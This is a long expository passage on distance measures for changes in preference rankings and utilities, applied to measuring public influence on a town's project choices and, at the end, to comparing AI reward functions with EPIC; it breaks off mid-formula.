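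No inequality like that of Diaconis and Graham connects the top-difference distance to the swap distance. The top-difference distance is 2ⁿ⁻¹ for exchanging the top two of n options and 2 for exchanging the bottom two, while the swap distance is 1 for both. Under the top-difference distance, the top exchange is 4 times as large as the bottom one for four options, 256 times for ten, and 262,144 times for twenty. With enough options, switching between the two distances can change the relative size of two changes by an arbitrarily large factor.

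The limits for weighted distances compare a weighted swap distance with a footrule that uses matching weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii prove that their two weighted distances are always within a factor of three of each other. Aveni and colleagues construct a footrule for the top-difference distance. With four options, it amounts to giving the places 8, 4, 2 and 1 points and adding up the points that options gain or lose. The top swap scores 8 on both distances, while the reversal scores 18 on the footrule and 22 on the top-difference distance. The top-difference distance is always at least as large as this footrule and at most one and a half times as large. These limits are useful for computing a distance approximately, but not for choosing the weights.

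### Weights on pairs of options

Weights can also belong to pairs of options, as betweenness allows. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2019) give an example in *Is the Preference of the Majority Representative?*, where a pair's weight is the difference between the two options' positions in a reference ranking, divided by the number of options. If the reference is clinic, buses, park, stadium, the clinic and the buses have a weight of 1/4, and the clinic and the stadium have a weight of 3/4. Counting each pair once, reversing the whole ranking gives a distance of 2.5 and swapping the top two options gives 0.25. The reversal is ten times as large as the top swap, compared with six times under the swap distance.

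In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), Nishimura and Ok list Bhattacharya and Gravel's distance among those that treat a swap at the top of a ranking like one at the bottom. That is true when all pairs have the same weight. With unequal weights, swapping the clinic and the buses at the top can count for more than swapping the park and the stadium, but only because the clinic and the buses have a larger weight as a pair, wherever a resident ranks them.

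Distances based on pair weights are easy to normalise. *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance* (2024) divides by the total weight, so a full reversal always has distance 1. For any two rankings A and B, the distances from A to B and from A to the reverse of B then add up to 1.

Pair weights also fit well with majority voting. Bhattacharya and Gravel prove that, for any distance that satisfies betweenness, the preference of the majority has the smallest total distance from the individual preferences. They also prove the converse, that a distance without betweenness can't guarantee this. The top-difference distance is one that can't. Suppose that seven people rank three projects:

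- three choose buses, clinic, park
- three choose park, clinic, buses
- one chooses clinic, buses, park

The clinic beats both the buses and the park by four votes to three, and the majority's ranking is clinic, buses, park. Its total top-difference distance from the seven rankings is 30. The ranking buses, clinic, park is closer, with a total of 28, because only one person puts the clinic first and the top-difference distance gives extra weight to first places. In a town that decides by majority, this distance therefore measures preferences by a standard that the town's voting rule doesn't follow.

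### Whose values the weights express

Critics can object that weights let the researcher's values into the measurement. Deciding that the clinic matters more than the park, or that first place matters four times as much as third, is a judgement about what people should care about. Nishimura and Ok allow such judgements in a version of their distance that gives each option its own weight. They suggest that a political analyst might use it to give the two main US tickets more weight than the minor ones, whatever the voters think of them. Weights are also open to abuse, because a researcher who sets them after seeing the data can make the reversal look almost the same size as the top swap or several times as large.

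The usual reply is that equal weights are a choice too, and Can's work on voting rules supports this. Suppose a group picks the option that could become everyone's favourite with the smallest total change in their rankings. In *Distance Rationalizability of Scoring Rules*, Can explains that measuring change by the swap distance gives the Borda rule, in which an option's points fall by the same amount with each place. Place weights lead to other rules that award points by place. Making the clinic the favourite of all seven people above takes 6 exchanges of neighbours, compared with 7 for the buses and 8 for the park, so the clinic wins with equal weights. If nearly all the weight is on exchanges between first and second place, the result depends mainly on how many people don't already put each option first. That is six people for the clinic and four each for the buses and the park, so the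 clinic comes last.

This shows that equal weights aren't neutral, but it doesn't make every choice of weights as good as any other. Equal weights leave a researcher nothing to adjust after seeing the results, which is an advantage in a dispute over who has influence. Unequal weights are easier to defend when they represent something others can check.

### Menus that people never face

The weights in the top-difference distance have a meaning because they count choices. But the distance counts choices from all menus equally, and the public never faces most of those menus. For example, no one has asked the town's residents to choose between only the park and the stadium, or from every set of three projects.

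Aveni and colleagues let this assumption vary by weighting menus according to their size. If only menus of two options count, the result is the swap distance (doubled, in their version). If all menus count equally, it is the top-difference distance. This family of distances also includes the unavailable candidate model, in which each option is independently unavailable with the same probability p. The size of a change is then the probability that it alters the person's choice. Swapping the clinic and the buses at the top alters the choice if both are available, which has probability (1 − p)². Swapping the park and the stadium alters it only if both are available and the other two options are not, which has probability p²(1 − p)².

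| Chance that each project is unavailable | Top swap compared with exchanging park and stadium | Reversal compared with top swap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 times as large | 1.2 times as large |
| 50 percent | 4 times as large | 2.75 times as large |
| 90 percent | 1.2 times as large | 5.2 times as large |

When each project has a 50 percent chance of falling through, every menu is equally likely, so the ratios match those of the top-difference distance. As that chance approaches 100 percent, menus with more than two projects become very rare compared with menus of two, and the ratios approach those of the swap distance. A researcher would therefore use the top-difference distance if half of all projects fell through, but few towns have a rate that high. If one project in ten fell through, the bottom of a ranking would matter far less.

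Another approach is to choose a distance that suits how the town decides. The town compares the projects two at a time and ranks them all, so each resident's preference between the park and the stadium affects the result as directly as their preference between the clinic and the buses. The swap distance suits this procedure better than the top-difference distance, even though the swap distance ignores most menus. If the town instead held one vote in which each resident named a favourite, only the first place in each ranking would affect the result. A measure that counted only first places would give zero when the park and the stadium swapped places, so it would not be a metric.

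Counting only the menus that people actually face has a drawback for measuring influence, because someone decides what goes on the menu. Suppose the council takes the clinic and the buses off the ballot before the vote. The residents then choose between the park and the stadium, so the part of their rankings that seemed least important settles the outcome. Their preference for the clinic or the buses can no longer affect the outcome, and a distance based only on this ballot would not show that it ever could have.

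## From one person's change to a population's change

The swap, footrule and top-difference distances each measure one resident's change. The simplest measure for the town is the sum of these distances across residents, which gives a total swap distance of 6 for the reversal and 5 for the shared swap. Totals depend on population size. A total of 5 could mean that everyone in the town changed something, but in a city of a million it is almost nothing. Dividing by the number of residents gives an average, which can be compared between places of different sizes. Both the total and the average assume that one resident's exchange counts the same as another's, which is an interpersonal comparison.

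A researcher could instead take the largest change that any one resident made, or count the residents whose rankings changed at all.

| Change | Total swap distance | Average swap distance | Largest swap distance for one resident | Residents who changed | Total footrule distance | Total top-difference distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 6 | 1.2 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Shared swap | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
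| Top swap | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Trade | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The reversal is larger than the shared swap by total swap distance but smaller by total footrule distance. Under the footrule, reversing a list of four is only four times as large a change as exchanging two adjacent projects, so five residents who each make one exchange change more in total. The reversal and the shared swap each reversed one pair in the town's own ranking. The town's ranking is therefore slightly more sensitive to residents' changes in the shared swap under the swap distance, and in the reversal under the footrule. The trade is larger than the shared swap by the top-difference distance, because two residents changed their favourite project in the trade, while the shared swap affected only the bottom of each list.

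The largest individual change is a poor measure of how much a big population has changed. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reversing their ranking in a given year, a survey that follows 5,000 people will include at least one reversal more than 99 percent of the time, and the measure will be at its maximum whatever everyone else did. Counting the people who changed is also flawed, because someone who swaps two minor projects counts as much as someone who reverses their whole ranking, and on a list of twenty projects nearly everyone will have swapped something.

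### Votewise distances

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko call rules of this kind votewise distances in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*. A votewise distance measures each person's change with a distance between rankings, then applies a norm to the resulting list of numbers. With the swap distance, the reversal gives the list (0, 0, 0, 0, 6), the shared swap gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the trade gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A norm is a rule for the size of a list. Doubling every number in the list must double its size, only a list of zeros can have size zero, and adding two lists together can't give a size greater than the sum of their sizes.

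The best-known norms are the p-norms. For a list of distances x₁ to xₙ, the size is

(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p)

where p is at least 1. When p is 1, this is the total. As p increases, the largest number on the list matters more, and in the limit it is the only one that counts. When p is 2, the four changes in the town have sizes 6, 2.24, 1 and 1.41. The number of people who changed is also a votewise distance. It is the total when the distance between two rankings is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ.

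The choice of p matters most when some people change a lot and others change a little. Suppose a million people each swap one pair of neighbouring projects. With p = 1, this is as large a change as 166,667 people reversing a list of four. With p = 2, it is only as large as 27,778 people doing so. A higher p suits someone who thinks a complete reversal is more than six times as significant as one swap. No p-norm of swap distances suits someone who thinks it is less than six times as significant, because every p-norm gives one person's reversal a size of 6 and five people's single swaps a size of at most 5. That person has to change the distance between rankings instead. With the square root of the swap distance, the totals are about 2.4 for the reversal and 5 for the five swaps.

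All p-norms are symmetric, meaning that the result doesn't depend on which resident made which change. A norm that isn't symmetric can give some people more weight than others, for example according to how likely they are to vote.

Elkind and colleagues state that every votewise distance is a metric, but this also requires that the size of the population's change never falls when one person's change grows. With two residents, for example, the size could be the sum of their distances plus ten times the difference between those distances, which is a norm. If both residents make one exchange, the size is 2. If one then makes another exchange while the other returns to their original ranking, the size of this second stage is also 2. Over both stages, one resident has moved by 2 and the other by 0, so the size of the whole change is 2 + 20 = 22, which breaks the triangle inequality because it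 is more than 2 + 2 = 4. All p-norms meet the extra condition.

Elkind and colleagues wanted to explain voting rules the way Can explained the Borda rule, where the winner is the option closest to a consensus. They found that almost any voting rule has such an explanation if every distance between profiles is allowed. Their proof uses an artificial distance that is 1 between a profile and any consensus on the "right" winner, and 2 between that profile and anything else. This satisfies the triangle inequality because any detour adds up to at least 2. The same freedom would undermine a measure of influence, because a researcher who had already seen the outcomes could set the distance between each pair of profiles to 1 or 2 to suit the conclusion and still have a metric. Votewise distances are harder to abuse because the population's change must be calculated from each person's change.

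### When two people trade rankings

Votewise distances compare each person's ranking before and after the change, so the trade has a total of 2. An anonymous distance compares only how many people hold each ranking. The trade did not change these numbers, so the anonymous distance is 0.

To calculate an anonymous distance, pair each person before the change with a person after it, using everyone once, and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. In symbols,

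A = min Σ d(≻ᵢ, ≻′σ(i))

where ≻ᵢ is the ranking of person i before the change, σ(i) is the person paired with them, ≻′ marks the rankings after the change, and the minimum covers every possible pairing σ. In the trade, pairing resident 3 with resident 5 and resident 5 with resident 3 gives a total of 0. Pairing everyone with themselves is always allowed, so the anonymous distance is never larger than the person-by-person total. In the reversal, the shared swap and the top swap, no other pairing improves on this one, and the two distances are equal.

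The anonymous distance is a metric on tallies but not on preference profiles, since it is zero between different profiles that have the same tally. The town has 7,962,624 possible profiles but only 98,280 possible tallies.

### The earth mover's distance

Dividing the anonymous distance by the number of people gives a version of the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. The name comes from picturing the two tallies as piles of earth and asking how much work it takes to reshape one into the other. *Understanding Distance Measures Among Elections* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance for piles in a row. Work is the amount moved times how far it travels, so moving an amount α from position i to position j takes α × |j − i|, and the distance is the lowest total work. The paper also gives a shortcut, which is to add up the gaps between the two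 piles' running totals.

Suppose that a survey asks whether the town should spend much less, less, the same, more or much more on buses.

| Answer | Before (percent) | After (percent) | Running total before | Running total after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Less | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| The same | 40 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| More | 20 | 20 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
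| Much more | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 40 percentage points, so the distance is 0.4 of a step per person. The change that produces the new answers in the fewest total steps is to move 10 percent of people from the middle to each end, two steps away.

Rankings can't be placed in order along a single line, so we measure how far a person has moved by the distance between their old and new rankings, such as the swap distance. By that measure, the town's four changes come to 1.2, 1, 0.2 and 0 exchanges per resident. When a question has only two answers, a person can move only one step, so the distance is the change in the percentage who say yes. A change in percentage points is therefore a kind of anonymous distance, though pollsters rarely describe it this way.

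This suggests adding up the changes in support that a pollster finds across all six pairs of projects. In the reversal, support changes by 20 percentage points on every pair, for a total of 120 points, or 1.2 exchanges per resident. The shared swap changes support by 100 points on one pair, and the top swap changes it by 20 points on one pair. These totals equal the earth mover's distances. In general, the total can be smaller than the distance but not larger, because each exchange by one person changes the count for only one pair.

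Boehmer and colleagues give an example in which the totals don't show a change. Applied to the town's projects, it starts with six people, one for each possible ranking of the clinic, the buses and the park. Later, they have split into two opposed camps, with three ranking the projects clinic, buses, park and three ranking them park, buses, clinic. Every pair splits three to three at both times, so a pollster who asked about pairs would find no change. But four of the six people must have made at least one exchange, so the earth mover's distance is 4/6, or about 0.67.

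Boehmer and colleagues also measured how well such summaries distinguish elections. If the names of voters and options don't matter, an election with four options and five voters, the same size as the town's, can take 4,095 forms. The vote counts for each pair separate these into only 513 groups, and Borda scores separate them into 131.

### Comparing different people

Most opinion polls survey different people each time, so nobody can tell how any one person's view has changed. An anonymous distance needs only the share of people who hold each view, so two polls of different people are enough. Using shares also lets researchers compare populations of different sizes, whereas Elkind and colleagues define votewise distances as infinite when the number of voters differs. If the town grew from five residents to eight and the vote between the clinic and the buses went from 3–2 to 4–4, the clinic's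 share would fall from 60 to 50 percent. If everyone still put the park third and the stadium last, the distance would be 0.1 exchanges per resident.

Populations also change when people are born, die or move. Suppose residents 1 and 2 leave and two newcomers arrive who rank the buses first, the clinic second, the park third and the stadium last. Nobody has changed their mind, so the person-by-person distance for the three who stayed is 0. But the vote has gone from 3–2 for the clinic to 4–1 for the buses, and the anonymous distance is 2. For a study of influence, the anonymous distance is the useful one, because the town's preferences did change and the council could respond to that change.

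When each survey samples different people, random variation between the samples looks like a change of opinion. If a population stays evenly divided on a question, two random polls of 1,000 people will still differ by about 1.8 percentage points on average. These errors go in both directions, but they don't cancel out when a researcher averages the sizes of many changes, because a size is never negative.

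### Changes that cancel out

When people change their minds in opposite directions, an anonymous distance leaves out some or all of the movement. If support for the clinic over the buses falls from 60 to 40 percent, at least 20 percent of people changed their minds. But the poll results would be the same if everyone had changed theirs, with the 60 percent moving to the buses and the 40 percent to the clinic.

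This affects the comparison between Easton, where support for more buses rose from 50 to 52 percent, and Weston, where it rose from 20 to 80 percent. The share of people who changed their minds could be anywhere from 2 to 98 percent in Easton, and from 60 to 100 percent in Weston. More people could have changed their minds in Easton, though this is unlikely. Spending was about thirty times as sensitive to the balance of opinion in Easton as in Weston, but not necessarily to the number of people who changed their minds.

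Whether the cancelled movement matters depends on how the society makes decisions. The town's majority vote depends only on the tally, so people trading rankings can't affect it, and an anonymous distance suits it well.

An anonymous distance is misleading if some people have more influence than others. Suppose the council secretly follows resident 5. After the trade, the council puts the buses first instead of the clinic, even though the anonymous distance is 0. Dividing the change in outcome by a preference change of zero gives no meaningful number, and the anonymous distance leaves out whose mind changed, which explains the result. A partial remedy is to calculate an anonymous distance within each group that might have unequal influence, such as each income group, and add the results. If residents 3 and 5 belong to different groups, the trade is a change of 1 in each group and 2 overall.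 Researchers can do this with polls of different people, as Gilens did when he recorded support separately at different income levels, but they have to guess in advance which groups matter.

### Distances that also rename the options

Some distances between elections ignore the names of both the voters and the options. *How Similar Are Two Elections?* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2026) defines the isomorphic distance as the smallest total distance over all pairings of voters and all renamings of the options. It is zero exactly when some pairing and renaming makes the two elections identical.

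Ignoring names is useful when they carry no information, for instance in comparing elections held in different countries. *Map of Elections* (Szufa, 2024) gives an example in which three children rank a pig, a snail and a rabbit, and three adults rank pizza, salad and risotto. The two elections are identical once the names are removed. Researchers use such comparisons to check whether computer-generated elections resemble real ones, and to draw maps that place similar elections close together.

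A measure of preference change has to take the projects' names into account. Suppose every resident swaps the clinic and the stadium in their ranking. The three residents who ranked the clinic first each reverse five pairs and the other two each reverse three, a total of 21 out of a possible 30. The town's ranking becomes stadium, buses, park, clinic, so the clinic goes from most popular to least popular. The isomorphic distance is still 0, because swapping the two names undoes the change.

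| Change | Person-by-person distance | Anonymous distance | Isomorphic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Shared swap | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Top swap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trade | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone exchanges clinic and stadium | 21 | 21 | 0 |

The top swap has an isomorphic distance of 0 because it turns a 3–2 majority for the clinic into a 3–2 majority for the buses, which is the same result with the names exchanged. Faliszewski and colleagues don't propose their distance for comparing preferences at different points in time, which they give as an example of a use for distances that assume the same voters and options.

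Renaming the options also makes the calculation much harder. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that finding the isomorphic distance is NP-complete with either the swap distance or the footrule, and Szufa notes that with the swap distance it remains hard even when the voters are already paired. If the names of the options stay fixed, standard algorithms can quickly find the pairing of voters with the smallest total distance.

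### How surveys have measured the size of opinion change

Researchers rarely have complete rankings from the same people at two times, so studies of real populations have mostly used simpler units, most commonly the percentage point. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compares changes in Americans' preferences with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) summarises a larger collection of surveys and describes how big such changes usually are, based on the percentage of the public who favoured or opposed a policy each time pollsters repeated an identical question.

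Of 1,128 repeated questions, 58 percent showed no change as large as 6 percentage points, the study's minimum for treating a difference as more than sampling error. The rest produced 556 changes of at least that size, and 44 percent of those were smaller than 10 points. Only 13 percent were as large as 20 or 30 points, and these usually took many years. By this standard, Weston's 60-point rise would be extraordinary, and Easton's 2-point rise would count as no change.

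The 6-point threshold protects against mistaking noise for change, but it also excludes real changes of 2 or 4 points. Such changes matter when measuring influence because they can have large effects if a majority is narrow. A rise from 49 to 51 percent would not have counted as a change, although it could decide a referendum.

Page and Shapiro also checked whether opinion moved back and forth, which would make it misleading to compare only the first and last surveys. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to tell. Only 31 of these, or 18 percent, fluctuated, meaning they had at least two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or at least three changes within four years.

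These figures describe the balance of opinion. Page and Shapiro note that studies of individuals had given a different impression, in which many people's answers were unstable. The balance can be stable even when individuals' answers are not, because opposite changes cancel out. Support could stay at 80 percent while a tenth of the public moved each way. Page and Shapiro argue that people weren't merely answering at random, because support would then stay near an even split, whereas it varies widely from question to question. This is good evidence against random answers, but it doesn't show that individuals rarely changed their minds.

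Measuring change in percentage points requires asking the same question each time, but pollsters change their questions over the decades. Researchers can get around this with a latent scale. They assume that people's answers depend on a hidden position, such as how liberal they are, and on how sharply each question separates liberals from conservatives. A statistical model estimates both from the answers. Researchers can then place people from surveys that asked different questions on one scale, as long as enough questions link the surveys.

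Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, use this kind of measure to track how liberal the public was in each American state from 1936 to 2014, treating economic and social issues separately. They therefore measure change as a distance along a scale of liberalism. Latent positions, like utilities, have no natural unit, so researchers usually fix one by setting the scale's standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 1. A change of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation, and its size in everyday terms depends on how spread out the states or people were in the years used to set the scale. A change in preferences unrelated to liberalism, such as the town's shared swap of park and stadium, might not appear on the scale at all.

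In political science, Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017), in *A New Measure of Congruence*, use the earth mover's distance to measure congruence, the match between the preferences of voters and those of the politicians they elect. They criticise older measures for ignoring information in the data, requiring arbitrary decisions about how to divide answers into categories, and handling only one issue dimension at a time. They applied the new measure to debates about whether proportional or majoritarian electoral systems bring politicians closer to voters, and about what explains differences in congruence between Latin American countries. In both, the improved measurement made an important difference to the conclusions.

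They compare voters with politicians at one time, but the same calculation works for one public at two times, with the earlier survey in place of the voters and the later one in place of the politicians. With a single scale, the result is the average number of steps people must have moved. With several issues, the researcher has to decide how a step on one compares with a step on another, as with weights on pairs of options.

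The bus spending survey shows how much the unit can matter. The share who wanted more or much more spending rose from 30 to 40 percent, an increase of 10 percentage points. The share who wanted less or much less also rose from 30 to 40 percent, so the average answer stayed at "the same". The earth mover's distance was 0.4 of a step per person. If the council then raised spending, a researcher using the percentage in favour would find that it had responded to a rise in support, while one using the average would find that spending rose without a change in opinion.

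## Distances between utility functions

Distances between rankings ignore how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If resident 5 swaps the clinic and the buses in their ranking, the distance is the same whether their utilities were 10, 9, 1 and 0 before the swap or 10, 2, 1 and 0. A distance between utility vectors can distinguish these cases, as long as the utilities measure strength of preference.

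### Strength of preference from gambles

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that strength of preference can be inferred from choices between lotteries. A lottery here assigns a probability to each option, such as 90 percent to the clinic and 10 percent to the stadium.

To measure resident 5's utilities, a researcher can give the favourite project, the clinic, a utility of 1 and the least favourite, the stadium, a utility of 0. The researcher then offers a choice between the buses for certain and a lottery that gives the clinic with probability p and the stadium otherwise, and varies p until resident 5 finds the two equally good. If that happens at 90 percent, the buses have a utility of 0.9. The same procedure for the park might give 0.1.

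These numbers predict choices the researcher never asked about. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its options' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of the buses or the park has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Resident 5 should therefore prefer it to a lottery with a 45 percent chance of the clinic and a 55 percent chance of the stadium.

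Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist if a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never form a circle.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: if the person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference.

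Choices between lotteries fix the numbers only up to a positive affine transformation. Replacing u with a·u + b changes the expected utility of every lottery from E to a·E + b, which leaves their order the same when a is positive. No other change is possible, because the choices determine this ratio:

(u(buses) − u(stadium)) / (u(clinic) − u(stadium)) = 0.9

Once someone picks numbers for the clinic and the stadium, the ratio determines the number for the buses. Temperature scales work the same way, with arbitrary numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water. By contrast, cubing resident 5's utilities gives 1, 0.729, 0.001 and 0. The ranking is the same, but a person with those utilities would accept a 73 percent chance of the clinic in place of the buses, and resident 5 would not.

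People often break the independence condition, as in an example Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer 1 million dollars for certain to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of 1 million, a 10 percent chance of 5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. No utilities fit both choices. The first implies that 11 percent of the utility of 1 million is more than 10 percent of the utility of 5 million plus 1 percent of the utility of nothing, and the second implies the opposite. Two surveys that estimate utilities from different kinds of gamble may therefore find a change in preferences when nobody's preferences have changed.

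The numbers also combine how much a person likes an option with how much they dislike risk. Someone who became more cautious would want a higher chance of getting the clinic before giving up the buses, so their utility for the buses would rise even if they liked the buses no more than before. That rise may be a real change in preferences over risky policies, but it is an error in a study of what people think of buses.

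### Adding up the differences

The simplest distance between two utility vectors adds up the differences, option by option. The Euclidean distance squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root:

sum of differences = Σ |u − u′|

Euclidean distance = √(Σ (u − u′)²)

Suppose that resident 5's utilities change from (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 1, 0.1, 0). This reverses one pair, and the sum of absolute differences is 0.2. A change from (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0) to (0.2, 1, 0.1, 0) also reverses one pair, but the sum is 1.6. The Euclidean distances are 0.14 and 1.13. Both measures make the second change eight times as large as the first, which fits the idea that reversing a strong preference is a larger change than reversing a weak one.

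But multiplying resident 5's utilities by ten doesn't change the resident's preferences, and it raises the first sum of differences from 0.2 to 2. The first change was an eighth as large as the second, and now it is larger. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that Euclidean distance can also make opposite preferences look close together. For example, (0.001, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.001, 0, 0, 0) are 0.002 apart, but the first makes the clinic the best option and the second makes it the worst.

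### A distance without a scale

To remove the arbitrary scale, one can convert every vector to a standard form before comparing. For the change from (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 1, 0.1, 0), the steps are:

1. Subtract the mean, which is 0.5 for both vectors. The first becomes (0.5, 0.4, −0.4, −0.5) and the second (0.4, 0.5, −0.4, −0.5). This removes the constant b.
2. Divide each vector by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 0.906 for both. This removes the multiplier a.
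3. Multiply the two vectors together option by option and add up the results. The total is the correlation between them, ρ, which is 0.988.
4. Calculate √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0.08.

The result is half the Euclidean distance between the two standardised vectors. It runs from 0, for vectors that represent the same preferences, to 1, for exactly opposite ones. Uncorrelated vectors are 0.71 apart. The table gives this distance for six changes. In the two reversals, the new first choice gets the utility that the old first choice had, and so on down the list.

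| Change by resident 5 | Before | After | Swap distance | Sum of differences | Scale-free distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top swap, clinic and buses nearly equal | 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Top swap, clinic far ahead | 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 1, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Reversal, clinic and buses nearly equal | 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Reversal, clinic far ahead | 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
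| Loss of enthusiasm for the buses | 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Top swap, nearly indifferent | 0.51, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.51, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Under the swap distance, the town was six times as sensitive to resident 5 in the top swap as in the reversal. Under the scale-free distance, the ratio was about 13 if resident 5 found the clinic and the buses nearly equal, and 1.3 if resident 5 strongly preferred the clinic.

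When resident 5 loses enthusiasm for the buses, the scale-free distance is 0.35, more than four times that of the first top swap, but the resident's ranking doesn't change. The town's majority vote uses only rankings, so it can't respond to this change. Strength could be left out of the measure because the town never asked residents how strongly they feel. But someone studying influence might want to include it, because a measure without it can't show that strength of feeling has no influence on the result.

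Using utilities also reduces the problem of duplicate options but does not remove it. With utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, exchanging the clinic and the buses is as large a change as exchanging the park and the stadium. If the town splits the stadium into three sites that resident 5 values equally, moving all three above the park is about 1.3 times as large a change as exchanging the clinic and the buses. With the swap distance, it is three times as large.

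### Why this standard form

Instead of subtracting the mean and dividing by the length, one can standardise utilities by setting each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0, and then add up the absolute differences. The two methods can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Suppose that a resident who liked only the clinic and the buses comes to like only the clinic and the park, going from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1, 0). By the sum of differences, this change is larger than the top swap with the clinic far ahead (2 compared with 1.6). By the scale-free distance, it is smaller (0.707 compared with 0.714).

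In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) argue for using the mean and the length. After standardising, every vector lies on a sphere, and they measure the angle between two vectors, which is the distance along the surface. They prove that for four or more options this is the only distance of its type, apart from a choice of unit, that meets two conditions. The first is that renaming the options makes no difference. The second is that direct routes from one set of preferences to another, which preserve any agreement between the two, are always the shortest. For example, if Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her views by a direct route, and they agreed about two lotteries at the start, they continue to agree about them all the way.

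When we measure distance by angles, the stages of a direct route add up to the whole distance, as they do with the swap distance. This resembles Kemeny's betweenness condition. For example, going from a vector to its opposite through an uncorrelated one takes two stages of 90 degrees, or 180 in total. The correlation formula gives 0.71 for each stage but only 1 for the whole, so more frequent surveys would increase the total measured change, as with the square root of the swap distance. Both measures rank changes in the same order, because the correlation formula equals the sine of half the angle.

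The normalised swap distance is the chance that a person's change of preferences reverses the order of two options picked at random. The angle divided by 180 degrees is also such a chance, but for two lotteries picked at random so that the difference between them is equally likely to point in any direction. For the top swap, this chance is about 5 percent when the clinic and the buses are nearly equal, and 51 percent when the clinic is far ahead.

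The standard form is for measuring how far apart two sets of preferences are. Durand and colleagues warn against using it to compare utilities between people, although its shared scale makes that tempting.

### People who hardly care

The last row of the table shows a serious problem with the scale-free distance. A person who slightly preferred the clinic and now slightly prefers the buses has hardly changed, but their distance is 0.82, which is larger than the 0.71 for someone who gave up a strong preference for the clinic.

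Other ways of removing the scale have the same problem. The vector (0.51, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is a positive affine transformation of (1, 0, 0, 0), so people with these utilities would make the same choices between lotteries over the four projects. Any distance that ignores the scale must treat the first person, who is nearly indifferent, like the second, who cares only about the clinic.

A researcher can distinguish weak preferences from strong ones by adding outcomes from outside the list. Suppose resident 5 also considers a year of free rent, with a utility of 1, and a year of doubled rent, with a utility of 0, and that on this scale the projects are worth 0.51, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Swapping the utilities of the clinic and the buses then gives a scale-free distance of 0.01, compared with 0.82 for the four projects alone. For someone who values the clinic at 0.9 and the other projects at 0.5, the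 same swap gives a distance of 0.36. The results depend on which outside outcomes the researcher picks, and adding up changes across residents would also require assuming that rent matters equally to all of them.

Someone who is completely indifferent has no place on the sphere. Subtracting the mean leaves them with the vector (0, 0, 0, 0), which has length zero, so step 2 would divide by zero. Durand and colleagues exclude complete indifference because no distance fits it naturally. Skalse and colleagues leave the zero vector at the centre of the sphere, which puts it at the same distance from every other set of preferences. Someone who cared intensely and someone who barely cared would then move equally far by becoming indifferent.

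### Comparing the goals of AI systems

Much of the mathematics of scale-free distances comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function gives a number to each transition, meaning a state, the action the system takes and the state that follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Writing a reward function that captures what people want is hard, so researchers often estimate one from people's choices or behaviour, and then need to know how far the estimate is from the true reward function.

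The usual way to evaluate an estimated reward function was to train a system on it and watch what the system did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It will go to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unavailable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite. Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

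Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no effect on which policies are best, as with utilities. Another harmless change is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from state s to state s′. Here Φ gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Φ could measure how close a robot is to its destination. The robot then gains points for getting closer and loses them for moving away. In the long run, these points add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so they can't favour one policy over another.

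EPIC first removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

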